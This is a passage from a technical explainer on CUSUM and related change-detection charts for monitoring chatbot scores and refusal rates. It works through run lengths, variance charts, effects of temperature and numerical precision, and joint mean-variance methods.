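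Lorden's optimality result holds only in the limit as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, extended it to any γ, provided that the CUSUM's ARL0 is exactly γ. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) states this condition explicitly. Because of it, an operator who sets the threshold higher than necessary loses some of the benefit.

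The case for the CUSUM doesn't depend much on the choice of criterion. One objection to this criterion is that it is too pessimistic, since it assumes a bug appears when the chart is slowest to detect it. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic one in 1985, which averages the delay over the data before the change, and the CUSUM is close to optimal by that standard too when false alarms are rare.

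The assumptions of known distributions and independent observations are a bigger problem. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, describe the classical approach to an unknown fault as choosing one representative distribution and designing the chart for it, as with the choice of δ above. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, also notes that CUSUM is not necessarily optimal for a temporary change, such as one caused by an overloaded server that recovers within the hour.

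The theorems show that, for a lasting change of roughly known size, a cleverer way of adding up the evidence would improve little on a CUSUM, so an operator who wants shorter delays should look for a better statistic. They don't show that a CUSUM is the best possible monitor for a chatbot.

### Delay as information

The value of a statistic for detecting a particular change comes down to one number, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, the units of natural logarithms. If D is this number, then

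detection delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / D

The rule comes from the threshold needed to limit false alarms. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio from any given starting point has an average of exactly 1, so the chance that it ever reaches a value A is at most 1/A. Each observation adds one new starting point, so false alarms should come no more than about once every A observations. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives the formal result that a threshold of ln γ on the sum of log-likelihood ratios guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ. After a change, the sum climbs by D per observation on average, so it takes about (ln γ)/D observations to reach the threshold.

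When a normal mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the evidence required, no matter how rare they already are.

The rule overestimates the delay. For the one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, ln(938) is 6.84 and D is 0.5, so the rule gives 13.7 observations, compared with 10.3 from Siegmund's formula. The guarantee on false alarms is even looser. When the chart is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of 5 equals 5 nats, which guarantees an ARL0 of at least e⁵, or 148. The true ARL0, 938, is about six times that.

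In the earlier example, a bug lowered the hourly averages by 0.76 of their standard deviation, so each average provides 0.76²/2, or about 0.29, nats of information. For a downward chart with one false alarm every 90 days, the rule gives a detection delay of about 27 hours, and Siegmund's formula gives about 19.

If the chart adds up something other than the true log-likelihood ratio, it loses some of the information in the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* proves that the detection delay grows by the same factor by which the information shrinks. The paper's neural network learned a score that captured only 1/4.5 of the information, so by this result its delay was at least 4.5 times the minimum.

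The same formula explains the table of wrong guesses. A mean chart with reference value k extracts 2k(δ − k) nats per observation from a true shift of δ, which is largest when k = δ/2. A chart with k = 0.5 captures 75% of the available information if the true shift is either two standard deviations or two thirds of a standard deviation. If the shift is only half a standard deviation, the chart captures nothing by this measure. The sum then has no upward trend, but random variation can still carry it over the threshold, which is why that delay in the table was 28 and not longer.

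### A chart for refusal flags

Refusal flags are far from normally distributed, but the general rule works for any two distributions. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 2% of requests and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. A refusal is twice as probable after the change, so it adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693. An answer is slightly less probable, so it adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. The chart is therefore

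C = max(0, previous C + 0.693) after a refusal

C = max(0, previous C − 0.0206) after an answer

About 34 answers cancel one refusal. The sum tends to rise if more than 2.9% of requests end in refusal and to fall otherwise, so 2.9% serves as k here. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) writes the same chart in different units, adding 1 for each refusal and subtracting a k of 0.0289 for each request.

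At a 4% refusal rate, the sum rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079 nats, per request. A threshold of ln(100,000) = 11.5 gives an ARL0 of at least 100,000 requests. The delay is about 11.5 / 0.0079, or 1,450 requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that means at most one false alarm every ten days on average, and a delay of about three and a half hours. During the delay, the chatbot refuses about 58 requests instead of the usual 29.

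The operator can do about twice as well. Moustakides (2004) derives exact expressions for an idealised CUSUM that moves continuously. With a threshold of ν nats, the information that passes before a false alarm is e^ν − ν − 1, and before a correct alarm it is ν + e^(−ν) − 1. Siegmund's formula adds a correction for jumps to both expressions. Dividing the first expression by the information per request before the change (0.0063 nats), and the second by the information per request after it (0.0079 nats), gives approximate run lengths for the refusal chart.

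By this calculation, a threshold of 11.5 would produce less than one false alarm every 15 million requests. A threshold of about 6.5 is enough for an ARL0 of about 100,000, and it cuts the delay to about 690 requests. The logarithmic rule is so cautious here because a single request provides so little information about the refusal rate. The rule is good for a quick estimate, but an operator who used it to set the threshold would wait twice as long as necessary to detect a change.

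The sum on a refusal chart can take only certain values, so some ARL0 targets cannot be hit exactly. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* chooses the threshold that gives the smallest possible ARL0 above the target.

Bourazas gives a version for counts, which can be used when the logs contain only hourly totals. With 1,000 requests an hour, the operator adds each hour's refusals to the running sum and subtracts 28.9. For errors per hour, where there may be no fixed number of attempts, the operator subtracts the difference between the two rates divided by the difference between their logarithms. To detect a rise from 5 errors an hour to 10, the operator subtracts 5 / ln 2, or about 7.2, each hour.

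Hospitals use the same kind of chart to monitor deaths and complications after surgery. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a free package with a function that draws the chart from the two rates. The function can also adjust for risk, so that a failure counts as stronger evidence if the patient was likely to do well. An operator could make a similar adjustment by giving each topic its own expected refusal rate. A refused cooking question would then count for more than a refused question about explosives, and a change in the mix of topics would be less likely to cause a false alarm.

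### Why a falling refusal rate needs its own chart

A fall in the refusal rate can be more serious than a rise, because the model may have started to answer requests that it should refuse. The chart above doesn't help detect a fall. If the rate drops from 2% to 1%, the sum tends to fall towards zero about twice as fast, and alarms become even rarer. In a similar example from Bourazas for a normal mean, an upward chart with an ARL0 of 200 takes about 970 observations to raise an alarm after the mean has fallen by a quarter of a standard deviation. The lack of an alarm on an upward chart is therefore no evidence that the rate hasn't fallen.

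To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, the operator needs a second chart with new numbers. Each refusal subtracts 0.693, and each answer adds ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102. This chart is much slower than the upward one, whereas for a normal mean the two are mirror images. After the change, the sum rises by only 0.0031 nats per request, so the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 3,700 requests for an ARL0 of 100,000, compared with 1,450 for the doubling. Because refusals are already rare, each answer is only weak evidence of a fall, and even if the model stopped refusing altogether, it would take more than 1,100 answers in a row for the sum to climb from zero to 11.5.

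Running both charts at these settings would halve the combined ARL0 to about 50,000. Keeping it at 100,000 requires an ARL0 of 200,000 on each chart, which adds 0.69 to both thresholds. By the logarithmic rule, detection then takes about 90 more requests on the upward chart and about 220 more on the downward one.

A better way to detect a fall in the refusal rate is to send the model a fixed set of harmful prompts that it should nearly always refuse. If it normally refuses 98% of them, the rare event is an answer, and a fall to 96% doubles the answer rate from 2% to 4%. The arithmetic is the same as for the first chart, with refusals and answers swapped, so the delay is again about 1,450 prompts by the logarithmic rule, or about 690 with a properly tuned threshold.

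## What a mean chart does when only the variance changes

*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* states that the usual design of a mean chart assumes the standard deviation stays constant while the mean shifts. Such a chart is nearly unable to detect a change in variance alone when the variance falls. When the variance rises, the chart does raise an alarm, but the operator will probably misread it.

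Tuesday's scores from the earlier example (10, 4, 9, 6, 7 and 6) have the baseline mean of 7 but twice the baseline standard deviation. With k = 0.5, the first score raises the upward sum to 2.5. The second returns it to zero and raises the downward sum to 2.5. Neither sum exceeds 2.5 that day. But if the scores keep varying this much, several high or several low ones will eventually occur close together and push a sum past h = 5.

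### Run lengths when the spread changes

Suppose the standard deviation becomes s times its baseline value and the mean doesn't change. Dividing every z by s returns the standard deviation to 1. If we also divide k and h by s, every term in the update rule scales by the same factor, so the alarms come at the same times. The original chart therefore has the same run length on the changed stream as a chart with k/s and h/s has on the baseline stream, and Siegmund's formula applies with those two values.

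Take k = 0.5, h = 5 and a rise of 20% in the standard deviation. The rescaled values are 0.417 and 4.17, which makes b = 5.33. The formula gives about 229 observations for each one-sided chart and half of that, 115, for the pair. The same steps give the other rows:

| Standard deviation | Average observations until an alarm | If one observation is an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Over 1 billion | 140,000 years |
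| Falls by 20% | 6,800 | 9 months |
| Unchanged | 469 | 20 days |
| Rises by 20% | 115 | 5 days |
| Rises by 50% | 36 | 1½ days |
| Doubles | 14 | 14 hours |

The run length is this sensitive because the largest term in its formula is e raised to the power 2k(h + 1.166s)/s², which has s² in the denominator. The exponent is 6.2 at baseline, 4.4 if the standard deviation rises by 20%, and 22.3 if it halves.

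The spread in the table is that of the values the operator plots. If those values are hourly averages, a change in the spread of individual scores produces a smaller proportional change in the spread of the averages, because the averages also include ordinary variation between hours.

### Why a rise in variance looks like a run of false alarms

A mean chart is only moderately slow to react when the variance alone rises. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) tested a joint chart with an ARL0 of about 500, which needed 83 observations after a 20% rise and 9 after a doubling. The mean chart takes roughly 40% to 50% longer than this joint chart.

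The bigger problem is that the operator records these alarms as false. An alarm on the upward chart normally means that the mean has risen, so the operator compares recent averages with the baseline and finds no lasting difference. If the scores are symmetric around their mean, about half the alarms will come from the upward chart and half from the downward one, which makes them look even more like noise.

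After a 20% rise in the standard deviation, alarms come four times as often as the operator planned for. If the operator responds by raising the threshold h from 5 to about 7, the average time between alarms returns to 469 observations, but the chart then takes about 14 observations instead of 10 to detect a real shift of one baseline standard deviation in the mean. The operator also still doesn't know that the outputs have become less consistent.

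### The variance test in Trivium

Chang (2026), in *Trivium*, tested two detectors on a change in variance alone. The paper is about AI agents that keep a model of cause and effect and revise it over many episodes, but this test used synthetic data. In each of 20 runs of 500 episodes, the noise in an outcome had a standard deviation of 1.0 for the first 150 episodes, 2.5 for the next 150 and 1.0 again for the rest. The outcome's mean, given the known cause, never changed.

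Both detectors used the residual, the difference between the outcome and its predicted value. One averaged the squared residuals over the last 30 episodes and raised an alarm when the average passed 2.2 times its baseline. It detected the change in variance in all 20 runs, after a median of 6 episodes and never more than 13, but it raised false alarms before the change in 3 of those runs. The other detector tested whether the mean of the last 20 residuals differed from zero. It raised an alarm in only 0.5% of the high-variance episodes, no more than its usual rate.

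The mean detector in this test differed from Page's mean chart, so the result doesn't show that Page's chart misses a change in variance. Chang calls the detector "variance-invariant by construction", presumably because it divides by the current spread rather than a fixed baseline value. A mean chart with a fixed scale would have reacted. With s = 2.5, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the rescaled formula gives an average of 8 episodes before an alarm, hardly longer than the squared-residual detector took. That chart would have had about a 27% chance of a false alarm in the 150 episodes before the change, compared with 3 runs in 20.

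The squared-residual detector uses a moving window instead of a running sum, so it isn't Page's procedure either, although Chang describes it as CUSUM-style. The window explains the delay. The variance rose to 6.25 times its baseline, so about seven high-variance episodes out of 30 are enough to raise the average to the alarm threshold of 2.2 times the baseline. But if the standard deviation rises by less than about 48%, the expected average stays below that threshold even when the window contains only new data, and only chance can trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum can detect smaller rises because it keeps adding up the evidence. The test therefore shows that squared residuals can reveal a very large increase in variance in simulated data, but it doesn't show how well a variance CUSUM would detect a modest one.

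### What a fall in variance hides

With a smaller standard deviation, the sums rarely get far from zero. An operator will probably take the lack of alarms as good news, and sometimes it is, since a model that gives the same average quality more consistently has improved. In other cases, the reduced variability is itself a problem. Parakulum and Li note, for example, that low variability in the time between heartbeats can be a sign of disease. Their joint chart took about 92 observations to detect a 20% fall in the standard deviation, compared with 6,800 for the mean chart.

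A fall in variance can also hide a later shift in the mean, as Parakulum and Li note. If the mean rises by 0.4 baseline standard deviations, which is less than k = 0.5, only random variation can carry the upward sum over the threshold. That takes about 60 observations at the baseline standard deviation and about 1,020 if the standard deviation has halved.

The shift should have become easier to detect, because 0.4 of the old standard deviation is 0.8 of the new one. A chart redesigned for the new spread, with the same ARL0 of 469, would detect it in about 15 observations. Detection of shifts well above k is affected much less, and a shift of one old standard deviation still takes only about 11 observations to detect.

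### Changes in sampling temperature

The sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it takes less probable words more often. An engineer can change it by editing one number, so it is an obvious candidate cause of a change in variance alone.

The best evidence comes from models used as graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the scores that 11 models gave essays at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. No grader's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, but temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores for the same essay, depending on the grader. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 would therefore cut the standard deviation of repeated scores by at least a fifth.

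*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a smaller test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures, on a scale from −10 to +10. The standard deviation of the repeated scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Gemini ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures. At temperature 0.5, at least half of the responses got the same score all five times, so the extra variance came from no more than half of them.

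On live traffic, differences between requests would hide much of a change in variance. If variation between repeated runs of the same prompt accounts for 16% of the total variance, as in Żatuchin's data on brand recommendations, doubling the standard deviation of that variation raises the total standard deviation by only 22%. A mean chart would then take about 105 observations to raise an alarm. If the operator instead uses fixed prompts and subtracts each prompt's usual score, the standard deviation of the charted values doubles, and the chart raises an alarm after about 14 observations.

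The evidence on temperature is mixed for models that answer questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had GPT 5.4 assess the quality of written requirements at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no consistent effect on median accuracy or the spread between runs.

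In other studies, changing the temperature also moved the mean. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on three datasets and found that changing the temperature could change accuracy by up to 15%. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a Llama 3 base model answered 59.2% of trivia questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and only 33.6% at 2.0, though few operators would choose a setting that high. A temperature change can therefore affect almost only the variance, particularly for a grader, but an operator can't assume that it will.

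### Changes in numerical precision

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can slightly change the total. That order depends on the number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). A tiny difference can change which word is most probable, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

The rounding errors are larger in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, than in the 32-bit format FP32. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model answered the same 500 maths problems at temperature 0 on six combinations of GPU count and batch size:

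| Format | Accuracy in the six runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 86.8, 86.8, 86.8, 86.8, 86.6, 87.0 | 86.8 | 0.13 |
| BF16 | 87.0, 86.2, 85.8, 85.4, 88.6, 87.0 | 86.7 | 1.14 |

The mean is almost the same in BF16 as in FP32, but the standard deviation is about nine times as large. Suppose an operator ran this test once a day on whichever machines were free, built a mean chart while the model used FP32, and then switched to BF16, which takes half the memory and time. If the six BF16 results arrived in the order shown, the downward sum would pass 5 on the third day, signalling a fall in accuracy, and the upward sum would pass 5 on the fifth, signalling a rise, although the average had hardly moved.

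Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The effect was also less regular when the model sampled its words at random. At a temperature of 0.7, with four runs averaged for each combination, the standard deviation on the same problems was 0.10 points with FP32 and 0.32 with BF16. On a set of 30 competition problems, with 64 runs averaged, BF16 was more stable than FP32.

Those results also include a temperature change that shifted the mean, not just the variance. With FP32, the model's accuracy on the 500 problems was about 90.8% at a temperature of 0.7, four percentage points higher than at 0.

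Switching between two 16-bit formats can also change most answers. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware at temperature 0. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced a different output, depending on the model and the benchmark. Different wording doesn't necessarily change the score, so this result alone doesn't establish a change in variance.

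### Groups of users, collapsed outputs and stuck graders

The other likely causes are mostly hypothetical. For example, an update might help one group of users and harm another. If half of the requests score d standard deviations higher than before and the other half score d lower, the mean stays the same and the variance rises by d². A 20% rise in the standard deviation requires a d of about 0.66. That is a large change for the users who get worse answers, and a mean chart on the pooled scores would take about 115 requests to raise an alarm.

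If the operator knows which groups to monitor, it is better to give each group its own pair of mean charts. Detecting a shift of 0.66 standard deviations within a group takes about 22 observations from that group, or about 43 requests in total. The false alarm rate doesn't increase, because each pair of charts receives only half of the requests. A variance chart is more useful when nobody knows how to divide the users.

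A fall in variance could come from a model whose outputs have collapsed towards one answer, such as a writing assistant that starts giving everyone the same safe, mediocre paragraph. This is also a hypothetical example of a fault that appears after release, although low variance itself is common. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) raised the temperature as high as 1.5 because models that stand in for survey participants tend to give answers that vary too little.

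A grader that gets stuck on one value has the most extreme effect. If the baseline mean is 7, the standard deviation is 1 and the grader gives every answer a 7, z is always zero. Both sums then fall by 0.5 with every score until they reach zero, and they stay there. The same happens if the grader is stuck anywhere between 6.5 and 7.5. If it is stuck on 8, the upward sum rises by 0.5 per score, and the alarm comes within 11 scores.

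The new Mistral grader that Zhang and Yang tested was nearly stuck in this way, but because its average score also rose, a mean chart might have caught it. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), four small models rated the truth of statements, and their ratings were nearly identical across replications, even at a high temperature. Those models weren't stuck, because they rated different statements differently. An operator who saw no variation between repeats would therefore need to check whether the grader still distinguished good answers from bad ones.

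### Why refusals need counts

None of this applies to a single refusal flag, because its variance can't change unless the refusal rate does. The flag is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate.

The number of refusals in a day can change in variance alone, because it also depends on whether refusals come together. With n requests and a correlation of ρ between every two of them, the variance of the count is

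n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a model receives 1,000 independent requests a day and refuses 2% of them, the daily number of refusals has a variance of 19.6 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of requests multiplies the variance by 10.99, because there are so many pairs. The standard deviation rises to about 14.7, while the average stays at 20 refusals a day.

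Even a correlation of 0.01 can reflect large differences between days. It would result if the refusal rate were 0.6% on half of the days and 3.4% on the other half. The operator would typically see about 6 refusals on a low-rate day and 34 on a high-rate day. A hypothetical cause is a safety filter that malfunctions whenever traffic is heavy.

A mean chart on the daily count, with k = 0.5, h = 5 and the baseline standard deviation of 4.4, would then raise an alarm about every 5 days on average, instead of every 15 months. The 5-day figure is rough because the counts are now far from normally distributed. A chart that processes individual flags has the same weakness on a shorter timescale. On the refusal chart from earlier, each refusal adds 0.693 and the properly tuned threshold is about 6.5, so a single user who repeats a forbidden request ten times in a row can set off the alarm.

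The variance of a count can also change when the questions stay fixed, as in the maths test. Each answer there was either right or wrong, and p(1 − p) was almost the same in both formats. But with FP32 the model got nearly the same questions right every time, so the total hardly varied. If every question had had an independent 86.7% chance of a right answer in each run, the standard deviation of the accuracy would have been about 1.5 percentage points. With BF16 it was 1.14 points, about three quarters of that.

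Whether clustered refusals count as drift depends on the baseline. If users have always retried refused requests, the clustering is normal, and the operator should use the larger standard deviation from the start. If daily counts used to vary by 4 or 5 and now vary by 15, the outputs have changed, even if the monthly refusal rate is still 2%.

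## Adding a chart for variance, alone or together with the mean

A mean chart responds to wider spread only when several high or several low values happen to occur close together. An operator can detect wider spread directly by accumulating the squared distance of each value from the baseline mean, so that high and low values add to the same sum instead of cancelling.

### A CUSUM of squares

The formula comes from the same log-likelihood ratio as before. If the standard deviation of the standardised value z goes from 1 to s while its mean stays at zero, each value from a normal distribution contributes

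evidence = (z²/2) × (1 − 1/s²) − ln s

To look for a doubling, set s = 2, which gives 0.375z² − 0.693. Dividing by 0.375 leaves a sum that is as easy to update as Page's:

C = max(0, previous C + z² − 1.85)

To look for a halving, set s = 0.5. The signs reverse, and the sum grows when values are close to the mean:

C = max(0, previous C + 0.46 − z²)

While the process is in control, z² averages 1. The constant for a rise is always above 1 and the constant for a fall is always below it, so both sums tend towards zero. The constants are closer to 1 for smaller changes, at 1.19 for a 20% rise in the standard deviation and 0.79 for a 20% fall.

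Suppose a grader with a baseline mean of 7 and standard deviation of 1 starts alternating between high and low scores: 8.8, 5.0, 8.9, 5.3, 9.1, 5.1, then the same six again. The standardised values are 1.8, −2.0, 1.9, −1.7, 2.1 and −1.9. They average almost zero, but their standard deviation is about 1.9.

| z | 1.8 | −2.0 | 1.9 | −1.7 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
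| Larger of the two mean CUSUMs (k = 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Evidence for a doubling (nats) | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Variance CUSUM (nats) | 0.52 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 2.38 | 3.34 | 4.00 | 4.52 | 5.33 | 5.99 | 6.38 |

Each value resets to zero the mean CUSUM that the previous value raised, so neither mean CUSUM ever passes 1.6, however long the pattern lasts. The variance CUSUM passes ln 500, or 6.21, at the tenth value.

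A threshold of ln 500 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 500, but the true ARL0 is much higher here because squared values sometimes make the sum jump well past the threshold. Correcting for this overshoot gives an ARL0 of about 6,700. A threshold of about 3.6 is enough for an ARL0 of 500. With it, the alarm in the example comes at the sixth value, and the average delay after a doubling is between six and seven observations instead of about ten.

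### Rises are easier to detect than falls

Each observation provides 0.81 nats of information on average after the standard deviation doubles, but only 0.32 after it halves. A single extreme value can be strong evidence of wider spread, but evidence of narrower spread has to build up over several observations, because even a value exactly on the mean adds only 0.693 nats to the chart for a halving. If the grader gets stuck on 7 and never gives another score, the sum still needs nine observations to pass 6.21. That is much better than the mean chart, which would never raise an alarm for this fault.

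The chart for a rise has the opposite weakness, because a single extreme value can set off an alarm. This takes a value more than 4.3 standard deviations from the mean with the threshold at 6.21, or 3.4 with the threshold at 3.6. Normally distributed data hardly ever contain such values, but real scores may.

Small changes in spread are hard to detect in either direction. A 20% rise in the standard deviation provides 0.038 nats of information per observation, about as much as a shift of 0.27 standard deviations in the mean. As with a mean chart, it is safer to design for a small change. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the standard deviation has no upward trend unless the standard deviation rises by at least 36%, because z² must average more than 1.85 for the chart to trend upward. A chart designed for a 20% rise still uses 53% of the available information if the standard deviation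 doubles.

### Page's ranges and Hawkins's square roots

In 1963, Page extended the CUSUM to monitor spread by accumulating the ranges of small samples. The range is the largest value minus the smallest, so an inspector could calculate it without squaring any numbers. For decades afterwards, statisticians wrote far less about monitoring variability than about monitoring the mean.

In 1981, Douglas Hawkins suggested taking the square root of the absolute value of z, which turns a change in variance into a change in mean. If z is normal, the square root is close to normally distributed, with a mean of 0.822 and a standard deviation of 0.349. Subtracting 0.822 and dividing by 0.349 gives a standardized value that can go into an ordinary two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Doubling the standard deviation of z raises the mean of this value by about 1, the shift that these settings suit best,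 and halving it lowers the mean by about 0.7.

On the alternating scores, Hawkins's chart passes 5 at the fifth value. This is faster than usual because the values are all moderately large and none is extreme. On average the chart takes about ten observations to detect a doubling, while a likelihood chart with the same ARL0 takes about seven. But the square root reduces the effect of outliers, so a single value would have to lie about 7.5 standard deviations from the mean to raise an alarm alone. Hawkins's chart may well be the better choice for scores that are occasionally far off for harmless reasons.

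### The variance within each hour

The charts so far process individual values. For hourly data, the operator can use the variance within each hour, calculated around that hour's own average. Divide it by its baseline value and call the ratio V. With n requests in the hour, the evidence is

(n − 1) × [(V/2) × (1 − 1/s²) − ln s]

This is the earlier formula with z² replaced by V and the result multiplied by n − 1, because the hour's data contain n − 1 independent pieces of information about the spread.

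The bug described earlier, which lowers 0.8% of scores by three standard deviations, raises the variance by about 7%. At 1,000 requests an hour, the within-hour variance provides about 1.2 nats of information per hour, compared with 0.29 from the hourly average. With one false alarm every 90 days, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about six and a half hours for the variance chart and 27 hours for the mean chart. These figures assume that baseline scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in every hour.

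Using each hour's own average also prevents a lasting shift in the mean from affecting V, except in the hour when the shift happens. A CUSUM of individual squares can raise an alarm when only the mean has shifted, because a shift of one baseline standard deviation doubles the average of z² from 1 to 2.

### One likelihood ratio for both

A single fault often changes both the mean and the variance. McCracken (2012), in *Contributions to Joint Monitoring of Location and Scale Parameters*, gives an example from circuit manufacturing, where a badly fixed stencil changes both the average and the spread of the solder paste's thickness. The bug in the last example similarly lowers the average score and widens the spread.

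If the mean moves by δ and the standard deviation becomes s, the evidence from one observation is

z²/2 − (z − δ)²/(2s²) − ln s

With s = 1 this is the evidence on a mean chart, and with δ = 0 it is the evidence on a variance chart. The average evidence after the change is

δ²/2 + [(s² − 1)/2 − ln s]

The first term is the information from the mean and the second is the information from the variance. Because they add up, a joint chart can detect a combined change sooner than a chart that uses only one of them. In simulations by Parakulum and Li, their joint chart took 32 observations to detect a mean shift of half a standard deviation, 31 to detect a 40% rise in the standard deviation, and 19 when both happened at once.

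This simple joint chart needs assumed values for both δ and s, and a wrong guess can do more harm than on a mean chart. Suppose the operator designs the chart for a rise of one standard deviation in the mean and a doubling of the spread. Each observation then adds 0.375z² + 0.25z − 0.818. The next table compares the average evidence this chart accumulates with that of a correctly designed chart.

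| What really happens | Evidence per observation (nats) | With the right design |
|---|---|---|
| Mean up 1, spread doubles | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Spread doubles, mean unchanged | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mean up 1, spread unchanged | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Mean up 1, spread halves | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Mean down 1, spread unchanged | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Spread halves, mean unchanged | −0.72 | 0.32 |

Where the evidence is negative, the sum tends to stay near zero and any alarm is due to chance. In the fourth row, the mean has risen exactly as the operator expected, but the narrower spread cancels the evidence for the rise. A single joint CUSUM with fixed settings is therefore a poor choice for an operator who doesn't know what the next fault will look like.

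### Charts that estimate the change

The conventional solution is to run one chart for the mean and another for the variance. Hawkins and Zamba, in *Statistical process control for shifts in mean or variance*, describe this as standard practice in quality control. With CUSUMs, it requires four sums, to detect a rise or a fall in the mean and a rise or a fall in the variance.

The other solution is to estimate the size of the change from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart does this most thoroughly. After each observation, it estimates the mean and variance since every possible starting time of the change, and calculates how much better each pair of estimates fits the data than the baseline does. It raises an alarm if the largest result passes the threshold. *The design of GLR control charts* (Reynolds, 2013) studies this approach for detecting both small and large shifts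 in the mean and variance.

Until recently, the main objection to GLR charts was the amount of computation they need, since the number of possible starting times grows with every observation. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a package for R and Python that largely removes this objection. For each possible starting time, the package keeps running totals and treats them as the coordinates of a point. Only points at the corners of the cloud's outer boundary can ever give the largest likelihood ratio, so the package can permanently discard the rest without changing the result. In one example with a change in the mean, 12 candidates remained after 141 observations. For a chart of both mean and variance, the totals are the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares, and the expected number of candidates grows only with the square of the logarithm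 of the stream's length.

Estimating a variance from very few observations causes a different problem. If two scores in a row are identical, their variance is zero and the likelihood ratio becomes infinite. Romano and colleagues had this problem when looking for changes in the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, because two games can end with the same margin. They set a minimum of 1 for the estimated variance. To set the threshold, they shuffled results from earlier seasons a thousand times and chose the level that only 1% of the shuffled streams exceeded. The chart then detected a change in the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. An operator whose grader gives whole-number scores would need a similar minimum.

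Jiujun Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper approximation in 2010, which replaces the search over starting times with weighted averages of recent data. With x as the newest standardised value, the chart updates

u = λx + (1 − λ) × previous u

v = λ(x − u)² + (1 − λ) × previous v

and raises an alarm when u² + v − ln v − 1 passes a threshold. In control, u is close to 0 and v is close to 1, so the statistic is close to 0. It grows if u moves either way or v moves either way. The operator has to choose the weight λ. A small λ gives a long memory, which helps with small changes, and a large λ gives a short one, which helps with big changes.

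Adaptive CUSUMs keep Page's update but recalculate the assumed change as data come in. *Detecting changes in a multiparameter exponential family by using adaptive CUSUM procedure* (Wu, 2017) develops such a method for a broad class of distributions and illustrates it with the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The illustration uses one sum to detect a rise in the mean and another to detect a fall. In both sums, the assumed change includes a variance increase of at least 5%, so neither can detect a fall in variance alone.

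### How the eight-sum chart works

Parakulum and Li's chart runs eight adaptive CUSUMs, one for each way the mean and variance can change. Each of the two can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine combinations, and the chart leaves out the one in which neither changes.

Each sum uses the last time it was at zero as its estimate of when the change happened. It estimates the new mean and variance from the observations since then, leaving out the current one, because an unusual value would otherwise shift the estimates towards itself and then count as strong evidence for them.

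Just after a reset there is little or no data to estimate from, so the chart starts with a built-in guess that points in the right direction. For a rise in the mean, the estimate is

(1 + sum of z since the reset) / (4 + number of values)

and never less than 0.25. The effect is the same as starting with four imaginary observations that average 0.25. For a fall in the mean, the signs are reversed.

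For a rise in the variance, the estimate amounts to

(30 + sum of squares since the reset) / (22 + number of values)

and never less than 1.05. For a fall, the 22 becomes 30.6 and the estimate can't exceed 1/1.05. The squares are distances from the estimated mean, or from the baseline mean if the sum assumes that the mean hasn't changed. Parakulum and Li describe the initial guesses as a variance of about 1.15 for a rise and 1/1.15 for a fall. Those are the most probable values under the assumed prior distributions, but the formulas use averages, so the estimates really start at 1.36 and 0.95.

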